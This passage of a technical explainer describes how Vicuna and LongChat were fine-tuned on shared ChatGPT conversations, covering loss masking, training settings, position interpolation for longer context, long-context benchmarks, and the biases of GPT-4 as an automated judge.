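| Lima | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| End-of-sequence token | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
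| **Sum** | | **15.76** | | **2.99** |

The masked loss is 2.99, or about 0.60 for each of the five counted tokens. The unmasked loss is 15.76, and 81 percent of it comes from the question and the label. "Capital" and "Peru" have high losses because nobody can predict what a stranger will ask about. Training on the unmasked loss would push the model to guess such questions better.

The question and label's share of the loss somewhat overstates how strongly they push on the model. The model gives every possible token a raw score before calculating probabilities, and training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.999 for "Capital" and 0.3 for "Lima". Over the whole exchange, the question and label account for about 61 percent of the push and the answer for 39 percent.

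The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a masked prompt still shapes every prediction in the answer, and that the corrections also reach the computations the model performed while reading the prompt. The model therefore learns how an answer depends on the question. Masking doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because the model still has to process the prompt.

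One pass over the second photo segment trains the model on both answers in it. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so the model can't use the later answer to predict the earlier one.

The training code finds where each answer begins and ends by counting tokens. Different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, may split the same label differently, which can make the count wrong. If the count doesn't match the length of the text, LMSYS's current code prints a warning and masks the entire example. A developer who uses the code with another base model may then see a training loss of exactly zero, which means the model is learning nothing. An earlier version printed the same warning but went on training with a mask that might have been in the wrong place.

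Masking is still normal practice, but developers now apply it in several ways. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly is trained with a loss on every assistant turn, as Vicuna was. The version that reasons before answering is trained with a loss on only the last assistant turn, and the developers turn one conversation into as many as five examples that end at successive answers. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between invented characters, also applies the loss only to the final turn. In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), the model calls software tools while it works on images, and the researchers mask the tools' output as well as the user's messages. Reversing the mask trains a model to simulate the user, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

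Developers also have to decide how much weight each answer gets. If every token counts equally, a 500-token answer has fifty times the weight of a 10-token one. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loss that averages within each turn first, so that both answers count equally. It reports that this clearly improved accuracy in complex conversations. Other methods give less weight to turns that seem unreliable.

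### Tests of training on user tokens as well

Ignoring the user's tokens may not be best, since a model might learn something useful from predicting them, as it does from other text in pretraining. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once let customers choose how much weight to give the prompt in training, with a default of 1 percent of the answer's weight. OpenAI removed the option in January 2024.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten such weights from 0 to 1. They trained two LLaMA models on three variants of the Alpaca data, 60 runs in all, and scored each on thirteen benchmarks. In the variant whose answers were 0.08 times as long as its prompts, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, with the best overall results at about 0.24. They found no significant relationship between weight and performance in the other two variants, whose answers were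 3.3 and 7.8 times as long as the prompts. Their statistical model fitted those two cases badly, so they may have missed a small effect.

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual masked loss with one that counts both the prompt and the answer but leaves out the template's labels. Counting the prompt helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. When Llama-2-7B was trained on a data set with prompts averaging 217 tokens and answers averaging 8, counting the prompt raised its AlpacaEval score from 4.4 to 9.8 percent. When it was trained on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples with long answers, the score hardly changed, going from 33.1 to 32.9 percent.

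Shi and colleagues think that the full loss works by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Their measurements on LIMA fit this explanation. The model trained with the full loss predicted the training answers slightly worse than the other model (a loss of 1.45 compared with 1.37), but it predicted answers from a different data set better (1.17 compared with 1.32). An eight-token answer gives a model little to learn from and is easy to memorise, so the prompt adds useful material.

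This benefit is unlikely with ShareGPT. In the 50,000 examples that Shi and colleagues list, prompts average 204 tokens and answers average 831, about four times as many. That ratio lies between those of the two Alpaca variants for which Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect. A set of 50,000 examples is also not small.

A larger study seems to contradict this. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave separate weights to prompts and answers and trained 525 models, using five base models, three data sets and 35 combinations of weights. The standard masked loss did not have the best average score across five benchmarks in any of the 15 pairings of model and data set. The best combination of weights beat it by 6.55 percent on average.

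Both results are weaker than they sound, because the researchers chose the winning combination of weights in each pairing after seeing the benchmark scores. If the weights made no difference, each of the 35 combinations would have a 1 in 35 chance of coming first in a given pairing, and the standard loss would miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65 percent of the time. Picking the highest of 35 scores also guarantees some apparent gain. The gain was below 5 percent in nine of the pairings and between 10 and 21 percent in the other six, where it is harder to attribute to chance.

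A more detailed count in the same study supports masking. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the combinations on each benchmark separately, giving 75 cases, and the best combination gave the prompt some weight in 43 of them. They take this as evidence against ignoring prompts. But 30 of the 35 combinations give the prompt some weight, so chance alone would produce about 64 such cases. Combinations that ignored the prompt were best in the other 32, roughly three times as many as chance predicts. Developers whose datasets are small or contain short answers have good reason to try a small prompt weight, but the simple mask was a sensible choice for ShareGPT.

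### From the loss to a weight update

The training program doesn't change the model after each conversation. It calculates how a small change in every parameter would affect the loss, averages these results over a batch of examples, and then adjusts all the parameters once. FastChat gives these main settings, or hyperparameters, for Vicuna-13B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 128 sequences |
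| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs | 3 |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens |
| Weight decay | 0 |

The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. An epoch is one pass through the data, so over three epochs the model is trained on each segment three times. Vicuna's developers did not use weight decay, which pulls all the parameters slightly towards zero. LMSYS adopted settings similar to Alpaca's and did not report a search for better ones.

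FastChat also includes a complete command for training the 7B model on four GPUs. Each GPU processes two sequences at a time, and the program adds up the gradients from 16 rounds before it updates the model, so each step uses 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 sequences. The learning rate rises from zero during the first 3 percent of the steps, because large early updates could damage what the base model has learned. It then falls along a cosine curve, so the last steps change the model only slightly.

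If every sequence were full, the 370 million tokens used for Vicuna v1.3 would make about 181,000 sequences, or 1,411 batches. Training for three epochs would then update the model about 4,200 times.

The real number was probably higher, because segments made of whole rounds are rarely full. In the unofficial ShareGPT copy that Wang and colleagues used, the average segment has about 1,370 tokens, two-thirds of the limit. If Vicuna's segments were similar in length, training took about 6,300 steps. LMSYS's code fills the rest of each sequence with padding tokens, which don't count towards the loss but still take computing time. Joining several conversations in one sequence, as the developers of Mellum 2 and Megrez2 do, avoids most of this waste.

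### Fitting the training into memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Vicuna-13B needs about 28 gigabytes of GPU memory to run, according to FastChat. The training program also stores a correction for each parameter and two running averages of past corrections, which AdamW, the usual optimizer, uses to choose the size of each change. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total, or roughly 208 gigabytes for 13 billion parameters, while the largest A100 GPU has 80 gigabytes.

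LMSYS therefore divided this material among its eight GPUs with a technique called fully sharded data parallel training. Each GPU permanently holds one-eighth of the parameters, corrections and averages, about 26 gigabytes. When the GPUs reach a layer of the network, each one fetches the parameters it lacks from the others, does the calculation and discards the copies. This saves memory but requires the GPUs to communicate constantly. The program also does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than 32-bit numbers but take half the space.

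The intermediate results also take up memory, and their number grows with the length of the text. To work out the corrections, the program goes backwards through the network, using the results that each layer produced on the way forward. Gradient checkpointing keeps only some of these results and recalculates the others when needed. This takes one extra forward pass in total, or about a third more computation, but greatly reduces memory use.

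Longer sequences also need more memory for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. The ordinary method stores a table with a row and a column for every token, so raising the length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to Vicuna's 2,048 makes the table 16 times as large. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 such tables each. In 16-bit numbers, they would take about 0.5 gigabytes for a sequence of 512 tokens and 8.6 gigabytes for one of 2,048. Flash attention calculates the tables in small blocks inside the GPU's fastest memory and never stores them whole. The results are the same apart from rounding, and the memory needed grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

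## How LongChat was trained on longer conversations

LongChat followed Vicuna's recipe but was trained on conversations of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times LLaMA's limit. The three rounds about the photo program total 2,700 tokens, so one LongChat training example could hold them all, including both the program and the later answers that correct it. Flash attention kept memory use manageable for such long sequences. The main obstacle was LLaMA's way of representing positions, which stops working after 2,048 tokens.

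### Why LLaMA fails beyond 2,048 tokens

LMSYS tested the original LLaMA models on two simple tasks that required finding information in a text. The models answered every question correctly when the text was shorter than about 2,000 tokens, but got almost every answer wrong when it was longer.

Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta measured the same failure in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (2023). They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average −log p per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. On a collection of books, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.2 with a context of 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 with 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. LLaMA couldn't even answer a question at position 3,000 from evidence at position 2,900, which a model that could no longer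 use only the early text would still be able to do.

The problem arises in attention, where the network computes a list of numbers called a query for each token and compares it with the keys, similar lists computed from that token and the ones before it. Each comparison produces a score, and the higher the score, the more the earlier token influences the later one. The comparison alone doesn't depend on word order, so LLaMA adds information about order with rotary position embeddings.

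In LLaMA-7B, each query and key has 128 numbers, which the model treats as 64 pairs. Each pair is a point on a plane, and the model rotates it around the origin by an angle of mθ_j. Here m is the token's position, j is the number of the pair, from 0 to 63, and θ_j = 10000^(−2j/128). Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly:

| Pair | Rotation per token | Over 2,048 tokens | Over 16,384 tokens |
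|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3° | 326 turns | 2,608 turns |
| 32 | 0.57° | 3.3 turns | 26 turns |
| 48 | 0.057° | 117° | 2.6 turns |
| 63 | 0.0066° | 14° | 108° |

When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the difference between their rotations matters. The score therefore depends on the distance s = m − n and not on where in the text the two tokens are:

a(s) = Σ_j A_j cos(sθ_j + φ_j)

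The sizes A_j and the starting angles φ_j come from the content of the two tokens. Pretraining shaped them so that the scores make sense for distances up to 2,048, but did not constrain the scores at larger distances. Twenty-three of the 64 pairs don't complete a single turn within 2,048 tokens, so a longer text rotates them to angles that did not occur in pretraining.

Chen and colleagues showed how large attention scores can become by fitting a sum of this form to random points. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048 but exceeded 8,000 at longer distances. A score that large would draw nearly all the attention to one token. The curve is an illustration, not a measurement of LLaMA's own scores, but the jump in perplexity suggests that something similar happens inside the model.

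### Dividing each position by eight

LongChat avoids unfamiliar positions by scaling them down. Before calculating the rotation, LMSYS divided every token's position by 8, the ratio of the new context length to the old one (16,384 / 2,048). Position 10,000 becomes 1,250 and position 10,001 becomes 1,250.125. Fractional positions work because the position is only a factor in an angle. The last token in a full context now has position 2,048, so no pair turns further than it did in pretraining.

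LMSYS calls this step condensation. It requires changing only one line of code and no training, but it makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions now turns by about 7 degrees from one token to the next, instead of the 57 degrees the model was trained with.

A developer known as kaiokendev had also found this method and described it in a blog post about SuperHOT, a model whose context the method extended from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues learned of that post just before releasing their paper, which calls the method position interpolation. LMSYS pointed its readers to kaiokendev's blog. EleutherAI, a research group that later explained the method as "squeezing" a longer sequence into the original window, credits both kaiokendev and Chen's team at Meta.

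Chen and colleagues also offered a proof that squeezing is safer than going past the limit. At a fractional distance, the score stays close to a straight line between the scores at the two neighbouring whole distances, and pretraining has already made those two scores sensible. Their upper bound on the deviation from this line is about 600 times smaller than the known upper bound on scores at arbitrary distances. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the ratio doesn't mean a squeezed model works 600 times better.

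In their measurements, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 112 on books when positions were squeezed to fit 16,384 tokens with no further training. This was far better than the unmodified model's result but still useless. Perplexity fell to 7.05 after 200 training steps, below the original model's 7.2 at 2,048 tokens, and to 6.83 after 1,000 steps.

The researchers also trained LLaMA on longer text without changing the positions. They tested both kinds of model by hiding a five-digit number in repetitive filler and asking for it at the end. After 10,000 steps, the models with unchanged positions could find the number from up to 2,560 tokens away, only slightly farther than the original 2,048. The models with squeezed positions could find it across their full length, up to 32,768 tokens, after 200 steps. The test was lenient for both, since a model passed at a given distance if it found the number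 at least 20 percent of the time.

Later methods change the rotations in other ways or remove them. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* argues that a model needs the rotations to learn efficiently during pretraining, but that they then become the main obstacle to reading longer text.

### Fine-tuning on Vicuna's conversations

After condensing the positions, LMSYS cleaned the Vicuna conversations in the usual way, truncated them at 16K tokens and trained the models on them to predict the next token. It used 80,000 conversations for the 7B model and 18,000 for the 13B. Training cost $300 for the 7B model, or about 100 GPU-hours, and $700 for the 13B, or about 233 GPU-hours.

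LMSYS doesn't explain why it trained the larger model on fewer conversations. Training the 13B model cost about ten times as much per conversation as training the smaller one, although a model nearly twice the size needs only about twice the computation per token. Its 18,000 conversations were therefore probably much longer than average, unless LMSYS went through them more often or the training ran less efficiently.

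The 16K figure is a maximum, far above the average of about 3,000 tokens in Vicuna's data. A model trained on such data rarely has to use something a user wrote 12,000 tokens earlier.

### Testing long contexts with LongEval

Several developers were advertising long contexts in mid-2023, and there was no agreed way to check their claims. LMSYS released a pair of tests called LongEval along with LongChat.

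In the topic retrieval test, the model reads a long conversation in which the user moves from one topic to another, with 400 to 600 tokens on each. The user then asks which topic came first. The model only needs to find roughly the right part of the text and name its subject.

The line retrieval test requires more precision. The model reads a long list of lines, each with a random name such as "torpid-kid" and a five-digit number, and must return the number for one of them. LMSYS adapted the test from an existing one that identified the lines by number, which had confused smaller models. Both tests are easy to lengthen by adding topics or lines.

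| Model | Claimed context | Topic retrieval | Line retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-13B | 16K | Close to GPT-3.5 | Close to GPT-3.5 and Claude up to 12K, then lower |
| MPT-7B-storywriter | 84K | About 50% at 16K | About 30% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 8K | 46% at 6K | 32% at 5K |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 | 16K and 100K | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

LMSYS's main finding was that many open models fell short of their promised context length. Li, Shao and colleagues' *How Long Can Context Length of Open-Source LLMs truly Promise?*, the team's academic version of the work, reports the same result.

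LongChat-13B also fell partly short, as its accuracy on line retrieval dropped between 12K and 16K tokens. LMSYS suspected the drop occurred because these texts were nearly as long as the longest ones used in training. Few shared conversations are that long, so the training data probably contained little text at the last few thousand positions. LMSYS expected training on 32K-token documents to help.

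LongEval's scores also leave out some failures. A model might reply "sure, I will tell you the number" and then stop. LMSYS adjusted the prompts to make this less common and calculated accuracy only from replies that followed the instruction. This is a reasonable way to isolate the ability to find information in a long text, but it can make a chatbot look more useful than it is. If a model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions and got 54 of the other 60 right, it would score 90 percent, but a user would get the right number only 54 percent of the time. LMSYS's announcement doesn't give the share of excluded replies for any model.

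An, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that asking for the first topic hardly separated good models from bad ones in *L-Eval*, their set of 20 long-text tasks. Nearly all the open models struggled when asked for the second or third topic. The first topic is easier because it is always at the very beginning, so a model can name it without keeping track of the order of the conversation.

### Better answers about papers, worse answers to short questions

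LMSYS also tested the models on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Qasper F1 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 0.190 |
| Vicuna-13B v1.3 | 0.220 |
| LongChat-7B | 0.275 |
| LongChat-13B | 0.286 |
| GPT-4 (8K) | 0.356 |

The smaller LongChat beat the larger Vicuna, probably because it could process the whole paper. The papers in the Qasper sample that An and colleagues used average about 5,000 tokens, so Vicuna would have processed less than half of a typical one.

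LongChat-13B scored 5.95 on the short questions of MT-Bench, and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39. LMSYS described the two as comparable and saw no significant loss of performance. The 0.44 gap is uncertain because MT-Bench has so few questions, but it is slightly larger than the gap between LongChat and another chatbot, WizardLM-13B, which scored 6.35.

Squeezing the positions may account for some of the loss. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on five sets of short questions before and after extending it to 16,384 tokens, and its scores fell by 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points. The biggest drop was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, where the researchers think word order may matter most. But LongChat-13B was also trained on far fewer conversations than the 125,000 used for Vicuna v1.3, which could have lowered its score even if the positions had not been squeezed.

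### What the conversations contributed

LMSYS condensed the positions and trained on long conversations but did not test the two steps separately. That would have required at least two more models, one trained on ordinary long documents with condensed positions and one trained on the same conversations with the original positions.

Experiments at Meta provide the closest evidence on whether LongChat needed long conversations to handle longer inputs. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA to 16,384 tokens and more by training on the Pile, a general text collection. They found that the choice of text made little difference, and suggested that the model was only getting used to the new positions, not learning anything new. Their attempt to extend LLaMA without squeezing the positions failed. Together, these results suggest that LongChat could handle longer inputs because of the position change and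 some training on long sequences, which did not have to be conversations.

Training on conversations was still a convenient way to get a chatbot. An and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2's chat model in which they had changed only how positions were encoded. They used a different method, which raises the base of 10,000 in the formula for θ_j. This slows the slowest pairs most and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. The 7B version averaged 33.7 percent on exams and other questions with fixed answers, compared with 33.1 before the change. But on questions that called for a written answer, its win rate against GPT-3.5, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 40.1 to 22.1 percent. The researchers observed that such models often got lost in long inputs and stopped following the instruction.

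LongChat-7B showed no such collapse. Its win rate was 33.7 percent, compared with 29.4 for Vicuna-7B v1.3. This fits the idea that the conversations preserved its ability to follow instructions. But the 16K version of Vicuna-7B v1.5 had also been trained on ShareGPT conversations with squeezed positions, and its win rate was only 25.5 percent, which doesn't fit. With 96 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

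An and colleagues also ran LongChat-7B on the same written questions with only the first 2,000 tokens of each document. Its win rate was 29.9 percent, less than four points below its result with up to 16,000 tokens, so the extra text helped little on these tasks. On mathematics problems preceded by 16 worked examples, LongChat answered 10 percent correctly, compared with 19 percent for Vicuna, even though Vicuna's shorter limit cut off many of the examples.

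### Independent tests of LongChat v1.5

LMSYS later released LongChat v1.5, a 7B model based on Llama 2 with a context of 32K tokens. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 21 tasks in English and Chinese. The model scored 31.6 overall, compared with 26.8 for Llama 2's 7B chat model, which has a 4K context, and 44.7 for GPT-3.5 with a 16K context.

The advantage over Llama 2 was mostly in Chinese, where LongChat scored 23.9 and Llama 2 scored 14.3. In English, the scores were 34.3 and 31.0. The two models learned to chat from different data, so the Chinese result may reflect ability in the language as much as ability to handle long text. One English task resembles LongEval, since the model has to identify which of 30 passages a summary describes. LongChat got 30.5 percent right and Llama 2 got 9.8, but GPT-3.5 got 71.

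LongChat looked steady as texts grew longer. Bai and colleagues compared texts of under 4,000 words with texts of over 8,000 and found that LongChat's score fell by 7 percent, while GPT-3.5's fell by 17 percent. GPT-3.5 still had the better overall score.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, criticise benchmarks such as LongBench and L-Eval for mixing these two things. They propose subtracting a model's score on short texts from its score on long ones and dividing the result by the short-text score. In their tests, Qwen2.5-14B had a higher average on long texts than Llama 3.1-8B (40.7 compared with 36.3), but it lost 31 percent of its short-text performance, while Llama lost 17 percent. By this standard, LongChat v1.5 was a weak model, but its performance held up fairly well on longer texts.

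LongChat did less well on a stricter retrieval test. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) hid one sentence at various places in texts of up to 128K tokens and asked the models to repeat it. LongChat v1.5 scored 18.0, while the researchers' own 7B model, also based on Llama 2, scored 88.0.

The comparison is partly unfair because LongChat was built for only a quarter of the maximum length. Together AI's 32K version of Llama 2 scored only 27.9, even though it performed well up to its limit. But LongChat made many mistakes even between 16K and 32K tokens, within its claimed range. Fu and colleagues suspect that its developers fine-tuned it without enough continued pretraining first, meaning further training on ordinary text, here in long sequences.

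The amounts of data support this explanation. Fu and colleagues found that a model's performance was still improving after 100 to 300 million tokens of long text, that 500 million brought most of the retrieval ability, and that about 5 billion worked best. Chen and colleagues' 200 training steps come to about 420 million tokens, at 128 full sequences of 16,384 tokens per step, though *YaRN* (2023), a paper on a refined form of position interpolation, puts the total at a few billion. 80,000 conversations of average length contain only about 240 million tokens, and much of that text is in conversations too short to train a model on long distances.

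The share of long text matters as well as the total. Fu and colleagues raised the proportion of sequences longer than 4,000 tokens from about 30 to 70 percent, while keeping the balance of web pages, code, books and other sources. A model trained without this change had almost the same prediction loss but was much worse at finding the hidden sentence. Low perplexity on long text, which made up much of Chen and colleagues' evidence, is therefore weak proof that a model can use all of that text.

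### Whether fine-tuning needs long conversations

LongChat's training used the same conversations to teach a short-context model both to read long text and to chat. Developers now usually do these separately, first continuing pretraining on long documents and then fine-tuning on example answers. They can therefore ask whether the fine-tuning examples need to be long.

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) found that, after enough continued pretraining, ordinary short instruction data produced good results on long texts, and adding long synthetic examples brought no improvement. The paper also notes that earlier attempts to extend models to longer texts with minimal training, including position interpolation, fail even the test of finding a sentence hidden in a long text.

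*From 128K to 4M* (2025) extended models to contexts of up to 4 million tokens, then fine-tuned them only on examples shorter than 8,000 tokens, including some from ShareGPT. It deliberately left out the long synthetic instructions that other groups had used and found that short examples were enough for strong results. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) also relied on short conversations. In exploratory tests, it fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1-8B on UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT, and Tulu 3, a broader instruction set. The resulting model performed almost as well as Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

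Many long-context benchmarks test whether a model can answer a single question about a long document. In a conversation of a hundred turns, a model has to do other things, such as remember a correction the user made an hour earlier or notice that a new request replaces an old one. Long shared conversations contain examples of this, and short training data may not be an adequate substitute.

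## How the quality of the answers was judged

The claim that Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality came from an evaluation judged by GPT-4, which LMSYS itself called "fun and non-scientific". Within two months, other researchers repeated the evaluation and found biases in GPT-4's judgments. These biases also affect later comparisons of models trained on ShareGPT.

### Where the 90 percent came from

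LMSYS had GPT-4 write the test questions and selected ten in each of eight categories, among them role play, coding, mathematics and rough numerical estimates. It collected answers to all 80 from Vicuna-13B and four rivals. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer alongside one rival's and gave each a score out of 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS added up the scores for each pairing:

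| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 points are 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. On an average question, ChatGPT scored about 8.7 and Vicuna about 8.0.

The ratio would measure a share of quality only if zero points meant a worthless answer and every point marked an equal gain in quality. But LLaMA-13B, with no fine-tuning, got 513 points, or 74 percent of ChatGPT's total. If LLaMA's score is the starting point, Vicuna covered 125 of the 180 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT, or 69 percent. This figure is also rough, because it mixes scores from separate pairings. Vicuna's own total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the model it was compared with, a wider spread than the 55 points between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

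GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 36 of the 80 questions, or 45 percent. The ratio also doesn't measure this share, because a chatbot that scored 8 every time ChatGPT scored 9 would reach 89 percent without ever matching it.

The ratio was lower on MT-Bench, a different set of questions, where GPT-4 scored each answer on its own. A later version of Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, which is 80 percent of the 7.94 that Zheng and colleagues report for GPT-3.5. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, or 33 percent. Results also varied widely by subject. When the researchers compared models in pairs, Vicuna won 47.5 percent of its comparisons in the humanities and GPT-3.5 won 53.8 percent. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18.0 percent and GPT-3.5 won 63.8 percent.

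### The order of the answers

GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer it read first. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave it Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to the 80 questions in both orders. Vicuna won 51.3 percent of the time when its answer came first and 23.8 percent when it came second. Swapping the answers changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, even though the prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgement. When ChatGPT was the judge, it favoured the second answer, and Vicuna's win rate rose from 2.5 percent when its answer came first to 82.5 percent when it came second. The order mattered much less when one model was clearly better, as with Vicuna and Alpaca, where GPT-4 changed only four of its 80 verdicts.

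*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) repeated the scoring behind the 90 percent claim. Vicuna got 91.2 percent of ChatGPT's score when ChatGPT's answer came first and 98.7 percent when Vicuna's did. The mean was 94.9 percent, give or take 4.5 points. According to *Orca* (2023), which describes a later chatbot tested in the same way, LMSYS's setup showed the reference model's answer first, so the order probably lowered Vicuna's score by a few points. Position bias makes the 92 percent figure less precise, but it can't explain why it was so high.

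Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs of similar quality. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice and showed the two answers to three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders (percent) | Favoured the first answer (percent) | Favoured the second answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
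| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 was consistent on 86 percent of pairs in mathematics and coding but on only 42 percent in writing, the most common kind of request in ShareGPT.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result is a tie. A cheaper method is to choose the order at random, which evens out the advantage of position over many questions but leaves single verdicts unreliable. Showing GPT-4 three sample judgements raised its consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent. It also made each verdict four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues were not sure that it made the verdicts more accurate.

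### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

A consistent judge may still disagree with the people who use chatbots, so Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes comparing answers from six models on MT-Bench. On the opening questions, where guessing would give 50 percent agreement, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85 percent of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

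Both figures leave out ties. The researchers also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed it when the order of the answers was swapped, so the 85 percent figure excludes cases where position bias decided the outcome. These exclusions left about 64 percent of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a human. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 33 percent.

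GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more often than they agreed with one another, partly because of how agreement is calculated. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one-third. If GPT-4 also votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that usually sides with the majority can therefore have a higher agreement rate than the people themselves. Measured against the majority vote, GPT-4 agreed 85 percent of the time and an individual rater 90 percent, although the rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

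Agreement with GPT-4 also depended on how much the two models differed in quality. It was close to 100 percent when one model was much better and about 70 percent when the two were nearly equal. The six models included LLaMA-13B, which lost most of its comparisons, and easy pairs like those raise the average. Someone using GPT-4 to choose between two similar data sets should expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

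Two studies of the original 80 questions found weaker agreement. In Wang, Li and colleagues' study, three of the researchers compared Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's, with ties allowed, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 52.7 percent of the time. Making GPT-4 explain its reasons before scoring, and averaging several scores with the answers shown in both orders, raised this to 62.5 percent at about three times the cost. Dettmers and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the majority verdict of paid online raters, and 0.42 among the raters.

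Those raters preferred Vicuna-13B to ChatGPT. Ratings that Dettmers and colleagues calculated from their votes imply that Vicuna would win about 60 percent of direct comparisons on the 80 questions. On 953 other questions, written by volunteers for the Open Assistant project, GPT-4's verdicts imply that ChatGPT would win about 61 percent. Both the judge and the questions changed, but GPT-4 had rated the two models almost equal on the original 80, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference.

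### Padded answers and wrong sums

To test whether judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items thus became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

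GPT-4 did well on a test that used a crude kind of padding, in which every item appears twice. The test didn't include answers that added a little background or another example, which is how chatbots usually become long-winded.

GPT-4 had more trouble judging mathematics. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked the question directly. But when judging two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it calculated the three subtotals correctly and then added them up to $295.

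The researchers tested GPT-4's grading of mathematics on ten questions, showing it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. The best results came when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and was then given that solution as a reference, which reduced the failures to three. The sample is small, but LMSYS had also noticed that GPT-4 judged coding and mathematics poorly, and Vicuna was weak in both.

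GPT-4 may also favour its own answers. In Dettmers and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4's rating was 1348 when it judged the answers itself, compared with 1176 when people judged them. Such a bias could have helped Vicuna, since GPT-4 wrote some of the answers Vicuna was trained on. Zheng and colleagues found a similar tendency but had too little data to confirm a bias. The bias is hard to test for, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

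### Why ShareGPT suits a model judge

Models fine-tuned on ShareGPT learn to write the kind of answer these judges tend to reward. ChatGPT's replies in the data are longer, on average, than the answers in any of the other eleven data sets Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared. The replies also contain headings and lists.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on different data sets and compared each model's AlpacaEval win rate with the average number of unique tokens in its answers. Each token was counted only once per answer, so repetition didn't raise the number. The correlation was 0.96, which means that a model's win rate could be predicted closely from this count.

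The variety may not have caused the wins. A good explanation often needs more words than a poor one, so useful content could raise both numbers. The data sets also differ in other ways. Several with short answers come from academic language tasks, where a word or a sentence is enough. A model trained on them may lose because its answers are too brief to be useful, and a human judge would then agree with GPT-4. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's preferences reflect more than the models' ability, though they don't believe it merely counts unique tokens.

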